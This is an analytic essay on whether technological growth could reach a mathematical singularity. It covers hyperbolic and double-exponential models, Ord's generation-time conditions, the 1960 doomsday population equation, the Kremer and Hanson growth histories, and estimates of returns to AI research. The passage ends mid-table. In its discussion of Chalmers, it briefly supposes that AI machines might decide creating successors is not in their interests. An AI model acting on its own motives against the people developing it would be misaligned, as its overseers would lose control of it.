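Growth that follows the equation dA/dt = A log A overtakes every ordinary exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. The solution is a double exponential, A0^(e^t), whose value squares at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares once a year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three, and after ten years it has 1,025 digits. It is still finite on every date, because each squaring takes a full year and no finite number of squarings can turn 10 into infinity.

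But the gap between finite and infinite growth is narrow. Moravec found in 2003 that squaring the logarithmic factor brought the singularity back. Ord gives a family of functions, starting with A log A and A log A log log A, for which A stays finite at every finite date. Raising the last factor of any of them to a power even slightly above 1 makes A infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* takes economists' names for the two outcomes from earlier work. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises forever, and in a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time.

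Kurzweil prefers the double exponential. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so its total value to n users grows as n log n. Ord finds a similar effect plausible among AI researchers if each benefits slightly from the work of all the others, but he adds that any tendency for ideas to get harder to find could easily prevent it.

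Kurzweil's 2001 model also gives a double exponential, because it assumes that spending on computation rises exponentially. Sandberg questions this assumption, since better technology should make the economy richer and so raise that spending. With this link added, Kurzweil's model has a singularity. Kurzweil's main reason for avoiding one was physical rather than mathematical: "It is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. That is a good reason to think a hyperbolic curve must eventually fail, but it does little to show which curve fits better until then.

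### Each round takes time

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous. In practice, a system has to exist before it can help build its successor, so improvement comes in rounds. Ord compares this to a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough to ignore, but in AI research the equivalent step, which Ord calls the generation time, might be months for a new training method and decades for a new way of printing chips.

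If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible. Only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains are. If each round adds A², which would produce a singularity in the continuous equation, A grows double exponentially. If each round adds e^A, A grows like a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every round. A singularity is also impossible if generation times vary but never fall below some positive minimum.

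Generation times therefore have to shrink toward zero, and they have to do it quickly. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who wondered how a runner could complete infinitely many ever shorter stages.
- The gains add up to infinity.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In one, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. The times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... have no finite total, so A never becomes infinite. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. These times have a finite total, and A becomes infinite.

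The distinction between growth with and without a singularity can mean little in practice. Both processes start at 1. The one that never becomes infinite passes 10^600 in just over two years. The one with the singularity reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, but at year 100 it has added only about 516 to its starting value. Proving that growth has no singularity therefore doesn't show that it will be slow. Ord similarly points out that if AI research ran ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of its curve, it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

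Falling doubling times are also a poor guide to whether growth will reach infinity. Suppose every round takes a year, and the rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16. The doubling time falls from a year to six months to three months and continues toward zero, but with yearly rounds A can never become infinite. Rising growth rates can mislead in the same way. If a measure of AI grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That curve has no singularity, though many readers would mistake it for a hyperbola.

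*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation, calibrated to trends in AI, in which fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research elsewhere "generates a singularity within six years". "Singularity" here describes the behaviour of the model's equations. For real technology to follow those equations all the way to infinity, rounds of research would have to become arbitrarily short.

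Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could detect a singularity in advance. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, think that measurements can settle the question. They use the t* formula to show that capability reaches infinity no later than t* if it always grows at least as fast as kA^r, with r above 1. They propose estimating r from logged data, as the slope of the speed of progress against capability on logarithmic scales, and they show how limits on power and memory bandwidth can rule a singularity out. Ord disputes this kind of approach. He argues that a slope measured over a finite range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless the form of the equation is already known, because the feedback could weaken or strengthen at levels nobody has reached. In his view, a measured slope above 1 is still some evidence for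 explosive growth, but how far and how fast the generation time can fall also matters. He suggests that regulators require AI companies to report their generation time.

### When the infinity belongs to the measure

The equation also doesn't specify what A measures. The Elo ratings of chess programs, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly linearly. But the Elo scale is logarithmic, so the odds that the best program beats a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years.

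If the level of technology, A, becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too. A researcher who uses A and one who uses its logarithm will therefore agree about whether there is a singularity. They may disagree if one of them uses a measure with a maximum, because that measure cannot become infinite.

Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system gets 90 per cent of tasks right and improves by one percentage point a year. At the start it fails once in 10 tasks. By year nine it fails once in 100, and about five weeks before year ten it fails once in 1,000. At year ten it stops failing, and the mean time between failures becomes infinite. That curve is a hyperbola with a singularity at year ten, even though the percentage of correct answers has risen in a straight line from 90 to 100.

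The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 give infinite values at both the event horizon and the centre. Decades later, physicists established that the infinity at the horizon came from the choice of coordinates, so they call it a coordinate singularity. No change of coordinates removes the infinity at the centre.

One widely used measure of AI progress could reach infinity without contradicting physics. It is the length of task a model can complete, which METR, an organisation that tests AI models, calls a "time horizon". An infinite time horizon would mean that a model never fails at tasks of the kind METR uses, however long they are. Ord notes that the same model might still be poor at learning from experience or at inventing anything new. People might therefore find the result rather ordinary.

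### From acceleration to a ceiling

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is very likely. Some loops are quick, as when an AI rewrites the software that feeds it its instructions, but they improve only a small part of the system and soon run out of things to fix. If each round still raises capability by about the same percentage once the floor is reached, an intelligence explosion would go through four phases:

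1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter, and growth is super-exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and the curve levels off.

Suppose, for example, that every round raises capability by 50 per cent, that the first round takes a year, and that each round is 10 per cent shorter than the last. If rounds have no minimum length, infinitely many fit into ten years. Suppose instead that no round can take less than a month. The two models match for the first nine years, but in the second the acceleration ends after 24 rounds, a little over nine years in, when capability has risen about 17,000-fold. After that, capability grows at a constant rate of about 130-fold a year. At year ten, when the model without a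 minimum reaches infinity, capability in the second model is about 650,000 times its starting level.

Growth could finally stop at any of several limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, as may the best possible neural network of the best possible mind. Training data might lack information nobody wrote down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts about the world. Ord warns that an explosion might stop well below the highest of these limits, though people often assume it would stop only there.

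The acceleration could also weaken earlier if each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by less than the one before, a possibility the growth equation leaves out. Standard models assume that every doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful tasks at once.

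### What the modellers expect

Ord writes that he is unsure whether anyone working on these models believes capability will actually become infinite in finite time. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues expect friction to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-curve long before the singularity, as it typically does in finite natural systems. They add that people now use "singularity" for any rapid takeoff of AI, including exponential ones, which have no mathematical singularity.

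*singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out that Kurzweil derives formulas for hyperbolic growth in an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* and promptly dismisses them. In the book's *Epilogue*, he again rules out infinite computation but speculates that a civilisation able to colonise other universes could eventually exceed any finite level of intelligence, which he compares to a mathematical singularity. But exponential growth also exceeds any finite level if it continues long enough, while a mathematical singularity has to exceed all of them by a fixed date.

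Critics sometimes treat the infinity as a refutation. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to a book, takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in 14 years, then in another seven, "and so on", and objects that exponential growth is unsustainable. But growth whose doubling time keeps halving is hyperbolic, not exponential, and in this example it would reach infinity after 28 years. Since that is impossible, the pattern must break by then. It might still describe the first 20 years well, which can only be determined by checking it against data.

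Some economists have used the infinity to choose between theories. According to Sandberg, Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argue in a paper that a model of knowledge is plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Under the growth equation, an r above 1 breaks the first rule and an r below 1 breaks the second, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg objects that nobody has to believe a simplified model holds for all time. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, and astronomers still use it to predict the orbits of planets.

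On this view, something outside the model must take over by the date t*. The model can't show what that will be, and growth may not level off gently. Sandberg describes a study of cities in which wealth and innovation grow faster than population, so the growth equation has a singularity. According to the study, a city would run short of resources first, after which growth would reverse and end in collapse. Only a major innovation could reset the process, and each reset would postpone collapse for less time than the one before.

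## Does the long record of population and output point to a singularity?

The best-known hyperbola in the study of human history comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which extrapolated world population growth to infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. A little over 8 billion people were alive on that date. The formula had worked well for decades, however, and the feedback loop behind it underlies most arguments that history is heading for a singularity.

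### The doomsday equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow a logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people differ from flies because people can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might protect itself better against nature, in which case its growth rate would rise with its size. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

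N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly the 1/x curve. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time left before the final date, so the population would take 34 years to double from 1960 but only three and a half years from 2020. The formula typically differed from the 24 estimates by about 7 per cent.

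The fitted date, 2026.87, falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day "was a joke." The fit's margin of error was five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula with United Nations figures from 1960 onward and with modern historical estimates for earlier dates.

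| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimate or count (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.17 to 0.40 |
| 1700 | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.45 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 |

### When the fit failed, and why

Writers date the formula's failure anywhere from the 1960s to the 1990s because the population's growth rate fell below the formula's long before the total did. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or 1.5 per cent a year in 1960 and 1.9 per cent in 1975. The real rate peaked at over 2 per cent in the 1960s and fell below the formula's in the mid-1970s. By then the population was well above the formula's total, and it took another twenty years to fall below it. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above it in 1994.

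During those twenty years, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the forecast was doing well. A bibliography kept by the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists a 1987 item in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which appeared after growth had been slowing for two decades.

The cause was falling fertility, from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two now. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the formula, but the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, which it says would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the birth rate has fallen by roughly half. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point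 of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some such control to develop.

Even without the fall in fertility, population could not have followed the curve much longer. Kenya, one of the fastest-growing countries on record, reached nearly 4 per cent a year around 1980. Under the formula, the whole world would have grown at that rate by about 2002, and at 14 per cent by 2020. The acceleration had to end because people need well over a decade to grow up and have children, which limits how fast a population can grow.

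The 1960 paper also calculates how accurate the same forecast would have been if earlier rulers had made it with the evidence of their day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of the right date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30, and the paper gives its own forecast a margin of about 10. Much of this improvement comes from being closer to the date. As a share of the time remaining, the error is about a quarter for Charlemagne and Elizabeth and about a seventh for Napoleon and the paper itself. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a random model of self-improving software. As the explosion approaches in that model, even a forecaster who knows every parameter becomes no more certain of the remaining time in proportion to its length.

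### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer gave the hyperbola a firmer basis in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He argued that if each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, a population twice as large has twice as many useful ideas. Everyone can use an idea without using it up, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Kremer also assumed, following Thomas Malthus, that for most of history people responded to any gain in food by having more children, until income per person fell back to subsistence.

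In the version that Sandberg sets out, with A for technology and L for population, the two steps are

dA/dt = B × L × A

Y0 × (A × L)^(1−α) / L = a fixed subsistence income

B and Y0 are constants, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding reduces output per person. The second equation makes population proportional to A^((1−α)/α). Combining it with the first gives

dL/dt = B × ((1−α)/α) × L²

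This is the growth equation with an exponent of 2, so population follows a hyperbola. If α is one half, doubling technology doubles the number of people the land can feed. Twice as many people then improve technology at twice the rate, so the next doubling takes half as long.

Kremer tested the model by comparing population with its growth rate from a million years ago to 1990, and found that larger populations had grown faster until the recent slowdown. He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and little Flinders Island off from one another. All five presumably started with similar technology, so the model predicts that the larger regions would have more advanced technology when Europeans reconnected them, because they had more people to invent things. By about 1500 the Old World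 had roughly 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The Tasmanians had some of the simplest technology on record, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

The order is right, but there are only five regions, and they differed in more than population. Eurasia also had most of the large animals that people could tame and many of the best cereals. The comparison is decent evidence that isolated small populations make slower technical progress, but much weaker evidence on whether the relationship is strong enough to produce a hyperbola.

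Andrey Korotayev, a Russian social scientist, extended this kind of model to economic output. In one version, population grows in proportion to the surplus each person produces above subsistence, while the surplus grows in proportion to population. Total output then rises roughly as the square of population. Whenever the time left before the singularity halves, population doubles and output quadruples. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) reports that world output followed this pattern, a squared hyperbola, from the year 1 to 1973. One fit to output per person put the singularity in 2005. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that this date looks strikingly close to the 2008 financial crisis but calls the match essentially coincidental.

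Korotayev has also fitted hyperbolas to lists of historical milestones. Kurzweil's list gave a singularity in 2029, and one by the physicist Alexander Panov gave 2027. Korotayev interprets these dates as the point where acceleration turns into slowing, not a leap to infinity. Kevin Kelly objected to Kurzweil's chart because people remember fewer events from the more distant past, and the same objection applies here. Population figures are better evidence in this respect because each person is counted equally, whatever the century.

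### One curve or several eras?

The economist Robin Hanson looked at a similar record and saw a few eras of steady growth with abrupt changes between them. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted separate exponentials for hunting, farming and industry to two million years of world output. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, 900 under farming and 15 under industry. Each era multiplied output by a few hundred before the next took over.

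By these figures, farming sped up growth about 280-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. A third jump of similar size would give a doubling time between three weeks and three months. Hanson's fit "weakly suggests" that a new era could begin within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years". The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on two transitions.

If growth follows a single smooth hyperbola, it speeds up visibly for decades before the singularity. But if growth comes in several eras, as in Hanson's account, it can stay steady until shortly before the next jump, so a decade of ordinary growth is little evidence that no jump is coming.

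The historical data are too poor to settle the question. Estimates of the world's population in the year 1 differ by more than a factor of two, and nobody measured economic output before modern times. The economist Bradford DeLong, who compiled the series Hanson used, inferred early incomes partly from how fast population was growing, so any finding that income and population sped up together partly reflects his assumption. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures before the modern era are too unreliable to show steady acceleration, and that a few separate revolutions would explain the record about as well.

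Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, tests whether population (N) has grown hyperbolically by plotting 1/N against time. Hyperbolic growth would appear as a straight line that reaches zero at the singularity. From the eighteenth century to 2000, the points lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030. Before about 1700, the line is only a quarter as steep. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a different statistical method and also dates the start of industrial growth to about 1700.

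Had growth continued along the earlier curve, there would be about 800 million people today, and the singularity would fall in the year 3130. This undermines the 1960 paper's claim about how accurately past rulers could have forecast the date. According to the paper, Elizabeth I would have missed von Foerster's date by 110 years, but on modern estimates, a forecaster in 1700 would have missed it by about 1,100.

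*Hominid evolution* (2010) argues instead that a single hyperbola fits fairly well from the Palaeolithic to modern times. Its curve gives about 120 million people for the year 1, well below the modern range of 170 to 400 million. An error that size is easy to overlook on a graph where population rises a thousandfold or more, but it is large enough to hide the difference between steady acceleration and a jump. Yakovenko's version, with gentle acceleration before 1700 and a sharp change around that date, therefore looks more likely.

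### A forecast with chance built in

A fitted hyperbola is a single path, but real history includes plagues, wars and lucky inventions. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to include this uncertainty in the model. He treated world output since 10,000 BCE as a growth process that chance pushes up or down at every moment. The model gives a range of outcomes for each date, so we can measure how surprising each observation was.

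In Roodman's fit, each doubling of output raises its growth rate by a little under half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.55 in the growth equation. The median year in which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the system is unstable rather than as a literal forecast. When he added natural resources that people can use up, output could collapse as well as explode.

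Most of the historical observations fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. If the model described the randomness correctly, only about a fifth should fall in that range. The record looks smoother than the model predicts, perhaps because the people who compiled the old figures filled gaps with smooth guesses.

A more serious weakness of the 2047 date is that Roodman's main model includes only total output, with no separate term for births. The model therefore treats a few decades of slow growth as a temporary random fluctuation, and cannot represent a lasting break in the feedback between wealth and population.

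### The slowdown since 1970

Output stopped following the hyperbola at about the same time as population. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by 4.9 per cent a year from 1950 to 1973 and by 3.2 per cent a year over the next three decades.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that the century after 1870 was exceptional because it brought electricity, running water, the car, modern chemicals and the telephone within a few decades. Each could transform daily life only once. Once indoor plumbing had spared women from carrying water, later improvements to plumbing could not free up that time again. Passenger jets reached their present speed in 1958.

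Gordon's main evidence is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of innovation. In the United States it was about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994. It recovered to about 1 per cent during the internet boom, then fell to 0.4 per cent in the decade to 2014.

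These numbers are hard to reconcile with a steadily accelerating economy, at least in the country at the technological frontier. They also count against an idea that Sandberg attributes to the systems theorist Francis Heylighen. Heylighen suggested that acceleration could have continued despite the break in the population trend, because parents had switched from having many children to investing more in each one. If better education had fully made up for the smaller number of children, productivity growth should have risen after 1970.

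Gordon's forecast of continued slow growth is less certain than his account of past growth, because it depends on his judgement that no coming invention will match electricity. The slowdown is also only weak evidence against Hanson's account, which expects steady growth within an era.

### Could machines restore the loop?

One reply to the slowdown accepts all of this evidence. In Kremer's loop, people produce ideas, and ideas support more people. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that the second step broke when families began to spend rising incomes on things other than more children. He adds that AI might repair the loop because it could turn money into researchers. A company that wants another researcher would buy computing power and run another copy instead of waiting for someone to be born and finish a doctorate.

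Machines have begun to supply the ideas. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an internal model. Li and colleagues, who describe the release, caution that the number of manuscripts does not measure the number of breakthroughs, and that nobody has yet shown that AI research feeds back strongly enough to cause explosive growth.

If the reply holds, the long record is useful mainly because it suggests that growth can accelerate for a very long time when the number of researchers rises with output. It is weak evidence of when the acceleration would resume. The dates 2026, 2030 and 2047 all come from curves whose pace depended on births, harvests and schooling, while the pace of a machine loop would depend on chips, electricity and how much of the work still needed people. Sandberg concludes that copyable minds would probably make growth extremely rapid.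 A machine loop could start from today's economy whether or not growth had ever departed from the old curve.

If the reply fails, Kremer's mechanism becomes a reason to expect slower progress. Yakovenko's curve, which uses World Bank figures slightly lower than the United Nations', has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030. That is probably too early, since the United Nations already puts the total at about 8.3 billion and projects a peak near 10.3 billion in the 2080s. A shrinking population would eventually mean fewer researchers. Charles Jones, in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), showed that in standard models of innovation, living standards then level off while the population dwindles. In that case the hyperbola was the early part of an S-curve whose steepest stretch is already over.

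Human population growth could also revive without machines. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018) points out that subpopulations with even slightly higher growth rates can come to dominate the total within a few generations. But a group of 80 million growing at 3 per cent a year would take about 150 years to reach 8 billion.

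## Would machines that design better machines keep accelerating?

The loop that I. J. Good described in 1965 depends on machines designing better machines, rather than on births as Kremer's did. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on how much each improvement helps with the next, which economists have recently begun to estimate.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good stated his argument in a couple of sentences. Spelled out, it has six steps:

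1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design a better machine than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The same holds for each successor, and each one builds the best machine it can.
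6. So machine intelligence rises far beyond the human level.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it follows only if the gains from one machine to the next don't shrink too quickly. Suppose the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third is 5 per cent better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first.

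### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers made this missing premise explicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

- There will be AI before long.
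- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a legal ban or unwillingness. Chalmers doesn't count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the argument nearly empty.

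He gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning that people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Emulating a brain isn't extendible either, since a more exact copy is no smarter than the original. Machine learning, which produced today's leading AI systems, is extendible because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

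The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer could then design something at least 10 per cent better than its designer could. The gains would compound, and 49 generations would multiply intelligence a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, over enough generations to reach AI++.

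Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is fairly thin. He points out that a relatively small difference in ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. But Turing built on decades of work by other logicians, and Konrad Zuse completed a working computer in Berlin in 1941 without relying on Turing's ideas. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle within the argument itself. He thinks motives are more likely to stop the process, since people might prevent the development of machines that can design better ones, or the machines might decide that creating successors was not in their interests.

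Chalmers also notes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. A claim about proportionate gains therefore means little without a specified measure. Economists have mostly chosen research output, which is easier to count than intelligence.

### A model of research

Their usual starting point is the model by Charles Jones:

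dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

As before, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, λ reflects duplicated effort, β reflects how fast ideas get harder to find, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by 29 per cent. Human research has avoided this slowdown mainly by adding more researchers.

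Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then L = CA, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. New ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β, so growth accelerates when λ is greater than β. This condition is a testable version of the proportionality thesis.

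The ratio λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. Many papers call this ratio r, but Ord uses r for the exponent in the growth equation, which here is 1 + λ − β. Both rise above 1 when λ exceeds β, but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. To avoid confusion, we can call the ratio "the returns to research" and keep r for the exponent.

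Growth just above the threshold accelerates slowly. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 7 per cent. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, growth is only twice as fast as at the start. If β were 0.3, it would be eight times as fast.

Growth just below the threshold also slows gradually. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, so the returns are 0.83, and replacing people with AI at first makes progress ten times as fast. After a thousandfold gain in efficiency, progress would still be five times as fast as it was under human researchers. The size of the initial speed-up could therefore matter more to people living through it than whether the returns are slightly above or below 1.

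### Estimates of the returns

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research from a period of steady progress. If efficiency grew at a constant rate, the increase in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The returns then equal the number of times efficiency doubled divided by the number of times research effort doubled.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* made this comparison, using the number of human researchers in the field as a measure of effort. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, found that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put the returns above 1. Other estimates, collected in Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, are more mixed:

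| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli's own estimate) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. The estimates are also based on human researchers, who may be a poor guide to AI researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers, because each copy of a model that a company adds is as able as the others.

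Tadepalli mainly objects that earlier models treat quantity as a substitute for quality. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output from a unit of computation, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of AI researchers have to wait for people to finish the tasks AI can't do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed number of AI researchers over more tasks.

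Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. The most relevant one uses the prices of openly available models to estimate how much less computation models need to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year, so the returns are barely above 1.

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Each doubling would automate about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, judging by how long humans take to complete 96 tasks that METR uses. After removing the part of the trend that comes from bigger training runs, Tadepalli puts the capability returns at 3.45, with a range from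 0.60 to 8.22.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. In 49 per cent of them, both kinds of returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development. A more robust finding is that efficiency had the weaker returns in 80 per cent of the simulations.

For the capability estimate, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. This probably makes automation look too easy, because some research tasks are hard for reasons other than length. A researcher may need only a minute to decide which of twenty experiments to run, but many years of experience to decide well.

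The efficiency estimate has a simpler problem, which is that nobody knows the rate of progress. Learning it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the simulations explode, more than learning all the other inputs together. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a sixfold annual improvement would put the returns at about 2.1, while Patel and Han's estimate of a little under twofold would put them at about 0.7. Both estimates concern the efficiency of training a model rather than running it, so they are only a rough guide. Still, they show that whether the loop can sustain itself depends partly on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress.

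### Is the loop sustaining itself now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much better models would have to increase research effort for the loop to sustain itself. It assumes that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which gives returns of exactly 1. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the scale developed by Ho and colleagues. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain is enough to double research effort, which works out to about 15 per cent more effort per point.

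The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower still.

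But 9 per cent is an average, and the gains have probably grown over time. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and reached four times its original level over the next eight, the recent gain would be 13 per cent a point, close to the threshold. So the calculation is reasonable evidence that the loop did not sustain itself over the whole period, but weak evidence about the latest models.

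The claim that AI could automate its own development is different from the claim that progress would then accelerate. An AI that did all the work of building its successor would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because each successor might improve on the last by less and less.

### Software, chips and factories

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. For each loop, the last column of the table gives the paper's rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated that loop and the ones above it. The odds leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

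| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and methods of using trained models | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% |
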